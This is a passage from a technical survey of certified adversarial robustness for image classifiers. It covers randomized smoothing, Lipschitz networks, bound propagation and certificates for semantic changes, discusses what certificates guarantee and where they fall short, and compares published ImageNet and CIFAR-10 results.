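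Randomized smoothing rests on the same principle. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of "bird" under noise. Cohen and colleagues point to a later result that, for any base classifier, $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of change in the image. The noise therefore gives the vote a known Lipschitz constant even though the network's is unknown. "Bird" loses its majority when $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ reaches zero, so the image must change by at least $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ before that happens, which is the radius derived above.

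### Sending a box through the layers

Smoothing and Lipschitz networks mostly provide guarantees in the l2 norm. For the l-infinity norm, the usual tool is bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each part of the network could take. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes its simplest form, interval bound propagation. The images within an l-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ form a box that extends $\varepsilon$ either way from each pixel value. The method calculates a box containing every possible output of the first layer, then does the same for each following layer.

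For a layer with weights $W$ and constant terms $b$, a box with centre $m$ and half-widths $r$ becomes a box with

$$m'=Wm+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is the weights without their minus signs. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the same rule for the first layer. Between such layers, most networks replace negative values with zero (an operation called ReLU), and the program does this to both ends of each interval. At the end, it compares the lowest possible score of the right label with the highest possible score of every other label. If the right label still wins, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

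For example, suppose an image has two pixels, with values 1.0 and 0.5. The first layer computes their sum and difference and applies ReLU to each, and the right label's lead is the first result minus the second. With a budget of 0.1, the sum lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and the difference between 0.3 and 0.7. The calculated lead is therefore between 0.6 and 1.4, which is always positive, so the prediction is certified. With a budget of 0.3, the calculated lead runs from −0.2 to 2.1, so the program can't certify the image, even though the true lead never falls below 0.4. The calculated range is too wide because the box method treats the sum and difference as independent, although both depend on the same two pixels.

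Such overestimates add up from layer to layer. Complete verifiers remove them by splitting the problem into cases, for example by whether the difference is negative, and bounding each one separately. The number of cases can double with every ReLU, so this works only if the boxes are enough to decide most cases early.

Ordinary networks give boxes so wide that they prove almost nothing. Certified training addresses this by calculating the worst possible loss in the final box and adjusting the parameters to reduce it. The resulting networks are easier to verify but usually lose clean accuracy. Adversarial training reduces accuracy less, but its networks are hard to verify. Surprisingly, replacing the boxes with tighter bounds during training tends to give worse networks. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that tighter bounds make the loss change more erratically, which makes it harder to reduce.

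The best current methods combine attacks and boxes. Melis and colleagues train a new network to give attacked images the same probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher network gives the clean ones. A separate loss term keeps the boxes small. Copying the teacher's outputs gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than copying its internal features.

### Comparing the methods

| | Randomized smoothing | Lipschitz networks | Bound propagation |
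|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | correct with a chosen probability, usually 99.9% per image | certain | certain |
| Usual norm | l2 | l2 | l-infinity |
| Cost per image | 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network | one run | one pass of boxes, or a long search for an exact answer |
| Suitable networks | any that copes with noise | specially built | specially trained |
| Scale | ImageNet, with large pretrained models | ImageNet, with up to 2 billion parameters | poor for large networks |

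Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that smoothing's 0.1% error rate makes it unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering the rate would take many more noisy copies. The formula for the cap suggests that, even without more copies, the largest possible radius would shrink only slightly. With 10,000 copies and $\sigma=0.5$, cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers it from 1.60 to 1.50. The computation required is a more serious drawback, because a camera that has to certify each frame as it arrives can't run a network 10,000 times per frame.

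### Removing the noise before classifying

A smoothed classifier's performance depends on how accurately its base classifier labels noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on such images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, left the classifier unchanged and first removed the noise with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Each step is designed for a particular amount of noise, so the program picks the step that matches $\sigma$, rescales the noisy image to suit it and uses the model to estimate the clean image. An ordinary classifier then labels that estimate.

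The certificate needs no new proof, because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier, and the derivation holds for any base classifier. A single denoising step also worked better than the usual long series of steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first estimate already uses all the information in the noisy picture, and that further steps only add randomness.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, tried to correct a weakness of this approach. The denoiser sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly, and the cleaned picture then differs from those used to train the classifier. They adjusted each noise pattern to mislead the classifier as much as possible after denoising, then trained the classifier further on the denoised pictures.

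The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, at five l2 radii.

| Method | Photographs tested | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

Part of the large gain between 2019 and 2022 comes from a more accurate classifier and more training data. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used has a clean accuracy of 88.6% without smoothing and was trained on more data than those in earlier methods. The gain is largest at small radii. At radii of 1.5 and above, the best networks trained specially for smoothing were still ahead, slightly at some radii and clearly at others, with a certified accuracy of 23.4% at 3.0.

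The figures in the last row are the highest, but they come from only 100 photographs, so each could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction. The comparison within that experiment is more informative. Further training on ordinary denoised pictures gave 68% at a radius of 0.5, 49% at 1.5 and 39% at 2.0. Choosing the hardest noise raised these figures by six, seven and one points, respectively.

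Guiding the denoiser with the original picture over many steps has helped less. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proved that a certificate remains valid with such guidance and tested the method on 250 ImageNet photographs. It reports certified accuracy only at radius zero, the share of photographs where the right label wins the vote with statistical confidence. This share rose from 38.4% to 46.8% at a noise level of 1.5 and from 26.8% to 32.0% at 2.0. At 1.0, the method of Carlini and colleagues remained slightly better. At 1.5, an earlier multi-step method without guidance was only three photographs behind the guided one.

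### Choosing the noise for each image

Each row of the ImageNet table combines several classifiers, because researchers report the best noise level for each radius. Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 comes from a classifier with 82.8% clean accuracy, and their 29.5% at 2.0 comes from one with 60.0%. Anyone who uses smoothing must choose one noise level, and so must accept lower accuracy at either small or large radii.

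*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level depend on the image. An attacker might then change the image just enough to switch the noise level, and the usual proof doesn't cover this because it compares two sets of noisy copies made with the same noise level. Sun and colleagues proved that the certificate still holds as long as the noise level is constant around the image. They use one smoothed classifier to choose the noise level and certify that choice, and another to label the image using that level. The final radius is the smaller of the two stages' certified radii. The error rates of the two stages add up, so each stage gets half of the permitted 0.1%. They also checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

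The first stage was trained by certifying each training image at every available noise level, with only 100 noisy copies, and recording which level gave the largest radius. The ImageNet results below, in per cent, include Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies the noise, by using the highest level that certifies the image.

| Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
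| Fixed at 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale, 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report that Dual Randomized Smoothing improves on Multiscale by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative gains, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At radius 2.0, Multiscale is ahead by 8.2 points. Smoothing with a fixed noise level of 0.5 does better than Dual Randomized Smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, even though only the dual method's classifier had further training.

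Fixed noise scores zero at a radius of 2.0 because of the sampling cap. With 10,000 copies and $\sigma=0.5$, no certified radius can exceed 1.6, however robust the classifier is. On ImageNet, the dual method therefore has the advantage of covering the whole range with one classifier, though it scores one to four points lower than fixed noise at the radii where fixed noise works. It also takes about 60% longer to certify an image (22.6 seconds instead of 14.1 in the test on CIFAR-10).

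### Cheaper smoothing in 2026

Another recent method, from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), reduces the computation needed for the noisy copies. It treats most of the network as linear near the image, so it can calculate roughly how the network's scores would vary under noise. It then draws the votes from this approximate distribution instead of running the network thousands of times. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing with about a tenth of the computation and no need to train on noisy images. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, certification was up to 494 times faster.

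Standard smoothing counts the network's own predictions, so its statistical bound applies directly to the network. In the faster method, the bound applies to votes from the linear approximation, so the guarantee depends on Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument that the certificate remains valid. The approximation is accurate for small changes, but the noise in smoothing is large, so their scores are hard to compare with those in the tables above.

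### Lipschitz networks on ImageNet

For years, networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 worked well only on small images. LiResNet, a 2023 network from the same research group as LipNeXt, extended the approach to ImageNet, with a certified accuracy of 35.0% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) but only 14.2% at a radius of 1.0.

Earlier methods for keeping matrices orthogonal trained unrestricted matrices and converted them into orthogonal ones at each step, which made larger networks too slow to train. Hu and colleagues instead update the orthogonal matrices directly, multiplying each by a small rotation. They approximate this rotation with a few matrix multiplications and correct the accumulated error after every pass through the data.

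LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, the layers that normally combine neighbouring pixels. A convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the picture, with or without reversing the sign of every pixel value. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each of four directions and mixes the results with the orthogonal matrices.

| Network | Parameters | Extra generated images | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1.0 | Certified at 1.0 |
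|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | | |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | | |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | | |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, so no single LipNeXt reaches both 41.2% certified accuracy at the small radius and 22.4% at the large one. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of BRONet trained with extra generated images, despite having more than 20 times as many parameters. Its lead is larger at 1.0, where it beats LiResNet by eight points.

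Larger networks seem to reach higher certified accuracy. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding more layers stopped helping once the network had 64.

Smoothing still achieves much higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt at this radius. The method of Carlini and colleagues reaches 54.3%, and even the original experiment by Cohen and colleagues reached 37%. LipNeXt's guarantee, however, has no margin of statistical error and requires only a single run of the network.

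On CIFAR-10, both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack have been measured at an l2 budget of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% accuracy after further training the classifier on denoised images. LipNeXt, trained with extra generated images, reaches a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a slightly smaller radius of 0.42. The leading network on RobustBench keeps 84.97% accuracy under attack but has no certificate. The highest certified accuracy at the 0.5 budget is therefore almost 20 points below what the best network appears to achieve. Because these are different classifiers, the true worst-case accuracy of any one of them need not lie between the figures.

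## What does a certificate cover, and what does it leave out?

The certificate for the gull picture was based on 9,900 votes for "bird" among 10,000 noisy copies, at a noise level of 0.5. The full certificate is that, with at least 99.9% confidence, this smoothed classifier gives the label "bird" to every image within an l2 distance of 1.11 from this photograph. Each part of that statement limits what the certificate covers.

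"This smoothed classifier" means the vote among one particular network's predictions on noisy copies of the image, with noise at 0.5. The certificate no longer applies if a developer retrains the network or changes the noise level. It also describes an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies. Near the edge of the certified radius, "bird" may get barely more than half of the votes, and a program that samples only 100 copies would then usually abstain. An attacker who can't change the label may therefore still be able to make the program abstain.

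A second photograph of the same gull needs its own certificate. The 99.9% confidence level also applies to each image separately. Among 500 certified photographs, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5, but the chance of at least one could be as high as $1-0.999^{500}$, or 39%. The norm and the radius restrict the guarantee most, because the images of the gull in fog and in the street both lie far outside the certified ball.

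### Constant does not mean correct

A certificate proves that the prediction stays the same, whether or not it is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a classifier that ignores the image and gives one fixed label with probability 0.75. With a noise level of 0.5, every image would get a certified radius of 0.34. If the fixed label were "bird", the classifier would be right on only 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

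A certificate can be valid even when the classifier's prediction is wrong. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a benchmark by counting a certified image only if the classifier labels it correctly, but someone who uses the classifier on new pictures doesn't have the right labels. If the classifier takes a foggy gull for an airplane, the certificate around the foggy picture can still be valid, but it guarantees only that small changes to that picture won't change the "airplane" label. The same is true of a picture that an attacker has already altered.

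Cullen and colleagues argue that the certified radius is a distance from the nearest image with a different label, which may be the unaltered original. They object to the common description of it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. A certificate is still useful if the attacker's budget is known to be smaller than the radius. The original image then lies within the certified radius of the altered one, so the classifier gives both the same label. That label may be wrong, but the attack can't have caused the mistake.

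Certificates can also help attackers, because they show where not to search. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues report an attack that uses certificates to find adversarial examples with smaller changes than comparable attacks need. They therefore advise developers to show certified radii only to trusted users. The attacker gains an advantage only beyond the radius, where the model had no guarantee anyway, so this is a reason to keep certificates private rather than abandon them. Cullen and colleagues also worry more broadly that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other protections. They argue that this false confidence could outweigh the benefit of partial protection, but they support this prediction about people's behavior mainly by analogy with data privacy.

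A published certified accuracy describes only the set of images it was measured on. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5. Each certificate covers one picture, and the share certified could be much lower on hospital scans or frames from a night camera. The meaning of a radius also depends on the data. Cullen and colleagues note that an l2 ball of size 2 might contain every picture in one collection but only the picture at its centre in another.

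### How large is a certified radius?

If each of $n$ values changes by $\varepsilon$, the l2 length of the change is $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt n$ is 388, so an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees protection against l-infinity attacks only up to $0.5/388$, or about 0.33/255.

The conversion in the other direction is just as unfavourable. An attacker with an l2 budget may spend all of it on one value, so an l-infinity certificate of 8/255 guarantees protection against l2 attacks only up to 8/255, or about 0.03. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule. A certified radius $r_p$ in the norm $p$ guarantees, against an attack measured in the norm $q$, a radius of

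$$r_q=\min\left(n^{1/q-1/p},\,1\right)r_p$$

The table compares some changes to such an image, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Change | l2 length |
|---|---|
| Every value by 0.33/255 | 0.5 |
| Every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit file | 1.5 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 12 |
| Light Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.08 | 31 |
| Half of the values by 0.3 | 82 |

A radius of 0.5 doesn't cover a change to every value by the smallest recordable amount, which was enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to change GoogLeNet's label. The largest radius in the ImageNet results above was 3.0, about a tenth of the length of light noise. A new background behind the gull could easily change half of the values by 0.3 on average, and the length of that change would be 27 times the largest radius.

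Certified classifiers can still do well on noisy images, because a certificate has to cover the worst direction of change, and random noise hardly moves an image in that direction.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

Larger radii would not solve the problem, because a large enough ball around an image also contains pictures of other things. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples from ImageNet. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the photograph by an l2 distance of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry changed it by 22. Both distances are smaller than that of the light noise in the table, so a classifier with a certificate on the goldfinch photograph large enough to cover that noise would also have to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

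Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different true label. If the certified radius around a correctly classified image is larger than $\varepsilon^*$, the classifier must mislabel some image within that radius. A better measure of distance would help only if it always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because a program could use the measure to label any image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled image.

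They demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using another team's network, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at an l-infinity radius of 0.4. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched slightly shifted and rotated training digits of other classes for the closest match, then changed the test digit towards it as far as the limit of 0.4 allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under the same limit. Forty people then labelled the results.

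At least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the handmade ones. The certified network kept the original label for 96% of the automatically altered digits, as its certificates require. Measured against people's new labels, its accuracy was 63% on the automatically altered digits and 12%, about the rate of guessing, on the handmade ones.

A simple classifier shows how a network can be both stable and wrong. Pixels in these digits are mostly near 0 or 1. A change of 0.4 can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 and lower a white one only to 0.6, so a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white would make the same prediction throughout the ball. But a person can clearly see a stroke at 0.4 on a black background, and such a stroke can turn a 3 into an 8.

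Networks trained to resist larger changes also agreed less often with people on the digits whose label had changed. When the digits were altered with a budget of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of them, while one defence with a reported 60% accuracy under attack at that budget agreed on 8%. Training on shifted and rotated digits improved agreement, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary one.

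Most certificates for photographs are still too small to cover changes that alter what the image shows. With an l2 radius of 3.0, an attacker could change 100 colour values by 0.3 each, enough to recolour a patch of about 6 by 6 pixels. That could erase a tiny gull on the horizon but not one that fills the frame. Under the l-infinity norm, there is less margin before a change alters what people see. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and other work that tries to make networks resist larger changes of 32/255.

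### Wrong labels with large certificates

An attacker can also leave the certified ball and look for a wrong label that has a certificate of its own. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did this with what they call the Shadow Attack. It has no limit on the norm of the change $\delta$. Instead, it tries to keep the change inconspicuous by maximising

$$-L(x+\delta,\bar y)-\lambda_c C(\delta)-\lambda_{tv}TV(\delta)-\lambda_s D(\delta)$$

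Here $\bar y$ is a wrong label and $L$ is the loss for that label, averaged over 400 noisy copies, so the attack looks for a picture whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label. The other terms are penalties. $C$ grows with the average change in each colour channel, $TV$ with the differences between neighbouring pixels of $\delta$, and $D$ with the differences between its colour channels. The resulting $\delta$ is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas. In one example, the altered picture still looks like a black swan, but the smoothed classifier labels it "hook" and issues a certificate.

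The table gives the average certified radius for unaltered pictures and for attacked ones with a wrong label.

| Images | Noise level | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

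On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger certificates than the right ones at every noise level. Ghiasi and colleagues say this is true of their results in general, but on ImageNet it holds only at the lowest noise level, where the difference is negligible. The attack was weaker on ImageNet because they tried only ten target labels to save computing time, so trying more labels might produce larger radii.

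The attack also worked against bound propagation, on CIFAR-10 networks with certificates for an l-infinity budget of 8/255. On average, these networks gave a correct label and a certificate to 28 to 29% of the unaltered images, and a wrong label and a certificate to about 33% of the attacked ones.

These certificates are all correct. The attacked picture is far from the original, and the classifier gives all its close neighbours the same wrong label. A large radius is therefore not a reliable sign that the label is right. It is less certain how inconspicuous the changes are, since Ghiasi and colleagues show examples but didn't test whether people notice them.

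### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, and a network adds and multiplies millions of these numbers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) showed that rounding can make a certificate false. Its search method found adversarial perturbations inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and of neural networks that a verifier had checked.

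The proposed repair is rounded interval arithmetic. For each result, the program stores a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, so the exact value always lies between them. The certificate then uses the less favourable limit, which makes the certified radius slightly smaller.

Murray worked out when rounding can cause a false certificate from a Lipschitz bound. The rounding errors in the leads for the original and altered images must together exceed the safety margin. That margin is the amount by which the image passed the check plus the amount by which the Lipschitz bound overstates how far the lead can fall.

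In the earlier example, the lead is 1.4 and the Lipschitz constant is 1. A radius of 0.5 requires a lead of at least $\sqrt2\times0.5$, or 0.71, so the image passes by 0.69. Rounding that shifts each lead by a millionth can't cause a false certificate here. It could do so only if the chosen radius were within about a millionth of the maximum and the Lipschitz bound were almost exact. Murray concludes that the danger is small for normally trained 32-bit networks, because most images pass by a comfortable margin. The risk is greater for complete verifiers, because their exact analysis has no overestimate to offset the rounding error. Number formats with fewer digits also increase the risk.

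### Certificates for blur, brightness and rotation

A ball in pixel space describes blur or rotation poorly, but a certificate can cover other sets of changes. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adds randomness to the strength of a transformation instead of to the pixels. To certify a picture against blur, it makes many copies, blurs each by a random amount and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions.

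This works because Gaussian blurs add up. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights following a bell curve of variance $\alpha$. Blurring a picture with variance $\alpha$ and then with variance $\beta$ gives the same result as blurring it once with $\alpha+\beta$. If an attacker has already blurred the picture with variance $\alpha$, the blur variance of every copy increases by $\alpha$, just as an attack in pixel space shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$.

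Blur can't be negative, so the random amount doesn't have to follow a bell curve. Li and colleagues found that an exponential distribution, in which small amounts are the most common, gives larger radii. The proof is short. Let the random blur have a mean of $m$, and let a share $p$ of the copies get the label "bird". When the attacker adds a blur of $\alpha$, the density of any total amount of blur grows by a factor of at most $e^{\alpha/m}$. The share of other labels was $1-p$, so it can grow to at most $(1-p)e^{\alpha/m}$. "Bird" keeps its majority while this is below one half, which means as long as

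$$\alpha< m\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

For example, with $p=0.99$ and $m=10$, the certificate covers every blur with a variance of up to 39.

Changes in brightness also add up, and so do shifts of the picture if the program fills the edges with mirrored pixels. Rotation is harder. After a rotation, the new pixels fall between the old ones, so the program has to interpolate, and two rotations by 15° don't give exactly the same picture as one by 30°. Li and colleagues therefore combine a list of angles with ordinary smoothing in pixel space:

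1. Rotate the picture by many closely spaced angles between −30° and 30°.
2. Calculate an upper limit on the l2 distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the nearest picture on the list.
3. Find the certified l2 radius of each picture on the list.
4. If all of them have the same label and every radius is larger than the limit from step 2, the label holds for all angles.

The second step uses a Lipschitz constant that limits how much the picture can change per degree. Resizing works the same way.

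The table gives results, in per cent, for 500 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network's clean accuracy was 74.4%. The attacks search for the most harmful setting within the stated range.

| Change | Certified accuracy | Same classifier under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, variance up to 36 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
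| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Resizing, ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

For blur and brightness, the certificates are large and nearly exact: accuracy under attack is at most one point higher than the certified accuracy. Raising every pixel value by 0.4 gives a change with an l2 length of 155, far more than any certificate in pixel space could cover. For rotation and resizing, the drawbacks of the guarantee seem to outweigh its benefits. Under attack, the ordinary network did about as well as the certified classifier on rotated pictures and 13 points better on resized ones. The ordinary network has no proof of robustness, but the attacker can vary only one number, so a cleverer search could do little better.

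Each row also describes a different vote, because the random changes used in the vote have to match the type of change being certified. One certificate can cover several types of change at once, but the guarantee is weaker. For blur, shifts, brightness and contrast together, all in smaller ranges, certified accuracy was 32.8%.

These certificates cover a mathematical operation, which may not match how real photographs change. The brightness formula allows values beyond black and white, but an ordinary image file cuts them off there, so two brightness changes no longer simply add together. A photograph of a gull at dusk is darker, but it is also noisier and has different shadows. Other changes, such as fog, have no simple formula.

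### Learning the set of changes from data

Where no formula describes a change, a network can learn it from examples. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a conditional variational autoencoder on pictures before and after a change. The model learns to describe each change by a short list of numbers, called a code, and to apply any code to a new picture. The permitted changes are those whose codes lie within a given radius. Smoothing over the codes gives a certificate against changes such as common corruptions or different lighting.

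The certificate covers only the pictures that the model can produce, which may not include the fog in future real photos. The paper defines measures of how well a learned set fits the examples and proves that its method satisfies them, but a good fit to past examples is evidence, not proof, that the set will fit future ones. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) takes a similar approach with classifiers that first predict named concepts, then use them to predict the label. It certifies these classifiers by adding noise to an image generator's codes and, separately, by flipping concepts at random. Those certificates also depend on what the generator can produce.

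*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) does not use a generator. For each picture, the method finds the 500 most similar training images and measures how they vary. It then adds strong noise in directions where these neighbours differ a lot, and little or none in the others. For portraits, the noise changes the mouth, hair or skin tone instead of covering the face in grain. The certified region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. If the neighbours' variance in direction $j$ is $\lambda_j$ and the usual formula gives a radius of $r$, the ellipsoid extends $r\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ in that direction.

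They tested this with a network that decides whether a face in the CelebA collection is smiling. At a noise setting of 0.5, certified accuracy on 100 pictures was 92%, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing, which had defaulted to answering "no smile". But Niazi and colleagues point out that the same setting means different amounts of noise in the two methods, so the two percentages refer to regions of different sizes. With their 100 noisy copies per picture, $r$ can't exceed 0.75, so the region extends at most three quarters of a standard deviation of the neighbours' variation.

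The ellipsoid also has no width outside the 500 or so directions in which the neighbours differ. An ordinary adversarial perturbation almost always has some component outside them, so the certificate doesn't cover it. The proof also keeps the noise fixed while the picture changes. In use, the program would look up new neighbours for an altered picture and so run a different vote, which the certificate doesn't cover. Dual Randomized Smoothing closes this kind of gap by also certifying the choice of noise. Finally, the method needs pictures that can be compared pixel by pixel, so it suits aligned portraits much better than ordinary photographs, in which a gull may be anywhere in the frame.

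### Guarantees for a whole collection of images

Each of these certificates covers a single image. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) instead proved a lower bound on accuracy over a whole shifted distribution. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change per image needed to turn the original distribution into the shifted one, so some images may change a lot and others not at all.

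The classifier adds random noise to each image once and labels the result, without a vote. Suppose two versions of a picture are a distance $d$ apart. Their clouds of noisy copies overlap, and the chance of a correct label can differ by at most the share that doesn't overlap. For Gaussian noise of level $\sigma$, this share is $2\Phi(d/2\sigma)-1$. The curve flattens as $d$ grows, so for a given average change, the total loss is greatest when every image changes equally. This gives the limit for an average change of $\varepsilon$:

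$$\text{accuracy after the shift}\ \ge\ \text{accuracy before}-\Big(2\Phi\big(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\big)-1\Big)$$

If a noisy classifier is 85% accurate and the average change is half the noise level, accuracy can fall by at most 19.7 points, to 65.3%. If the average change equals the noise level, accuracy can fall no lower than 46.7%.

If the distance is l2 length, the result covers an attacker who concentrates on the most vulnerable images. The distance can also measure the strength of a transformation. Kumar and colleagues tested changes in colour balance, hue, and brightness with saturation on CIFAR-10. One of their classifiers keeps a certified accuracy of 87.1% however much the colour balance shifts. It looks at a single randomly chosen colour channel and scales it to a fixed maximum, so making the red stronger or weaker has no effect. Calculating a certificate for a whole distribution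 took about 25 seconds. Cohen and colleagues needed longer for one ImageNet photograph, but the CIFAR-10 images are much smaller.

The limit requires the new images to be versions of the old ones under the chosen transformation, with the same labels. If anything else changes, the distance is infinite and the limit no longer applies. This happens even if the new place just has more gulls and fewer trucks, because no pairing of old and new images can then match all the labels. Someone also has to know how large the shift will be, which is hard before the new images exist. Kumar and colleagues say that distances of this kind may not suit more complex shifts such as weather.

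### Certifying a change of background

Robustness to background changes is even harder to certify. If an attacker could freely set every pixel around the gull, they could fill the background with a fire truck, and "bird" might no longer be the right label. A useful certificate needs a set of plausible backgrounds, and nobody has a formula for defining one. Tests on a fixed list of backgrounds, as with ImageNet-9, show whether a classifier is robust only for the backgrounds on that list.

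*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by describing the change in words. The method works with CLIP, which compares pictures with class names by turning both into lists of numbers called embeddings. A tester writes two descriptions, such as "a photo of a bird on a lake" and "a photo of a bird on a street". The embeddings of the two descriptions span a plane. The method splits the picture's embedding into a part inside this plane and a part at right angles to it, then rotates the first part from the lake description towards the street description and keeps the second fixed.

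At an angle $\varphi$, the lead of one label over another is

$$A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the picture and the texts. The program solves for the angles at which a lead reaches zero, and between those angles the label can't change. In one example, a picture of gyoza, a kind of dumpling, became steadily more "triangular". The label stayed "gyoza" for 77% of the way and then changed to "samosa".

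The calculation is exact, but it covers a path through CLIP's embeddings, not a set of pictures. Whether a real photograph of the gull in a street would lie on that path depends on how well CLIP's text and image embeddings match. Yang and colleagues allow for a mismatch of size $\delta$ by requiring a larger lead, but they let the user choose $\delta$ and don't measure the actual mismatch.

They checked the paths against sequences of pictures by comparing the share of each over which the label stayed the same. For generated pictures of pets with changing backgrounds, the two shares differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, against 10.2 for an older method that blends the first picture into the last. With real photographs, the difference for backgrounds was 3.0 points for cars but 14.9 for aircraft, where the older method did slightly better, at 13.0. The difference was zero for two other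 collections, but a zero can also mean that the label never changed along the sequence, which is little evidence of where a label would change. CLIP, the model under test, also ordered the real photographs, so this part of the check isn't independent of it.

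## Does training against attacks also protect against corruption?

Fog changes an image far more than any certified radius allows, so a proof of robustness to small pixel changes doesn't apply to it. Training against attacks could still help in fog if the same weakness causes a classifier's mistakes on both foggy and attacked images. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2019, partly because they averaged results over different corruptions, and such training helps with some and hurts with others.

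### From errors in noise to nearby attacks

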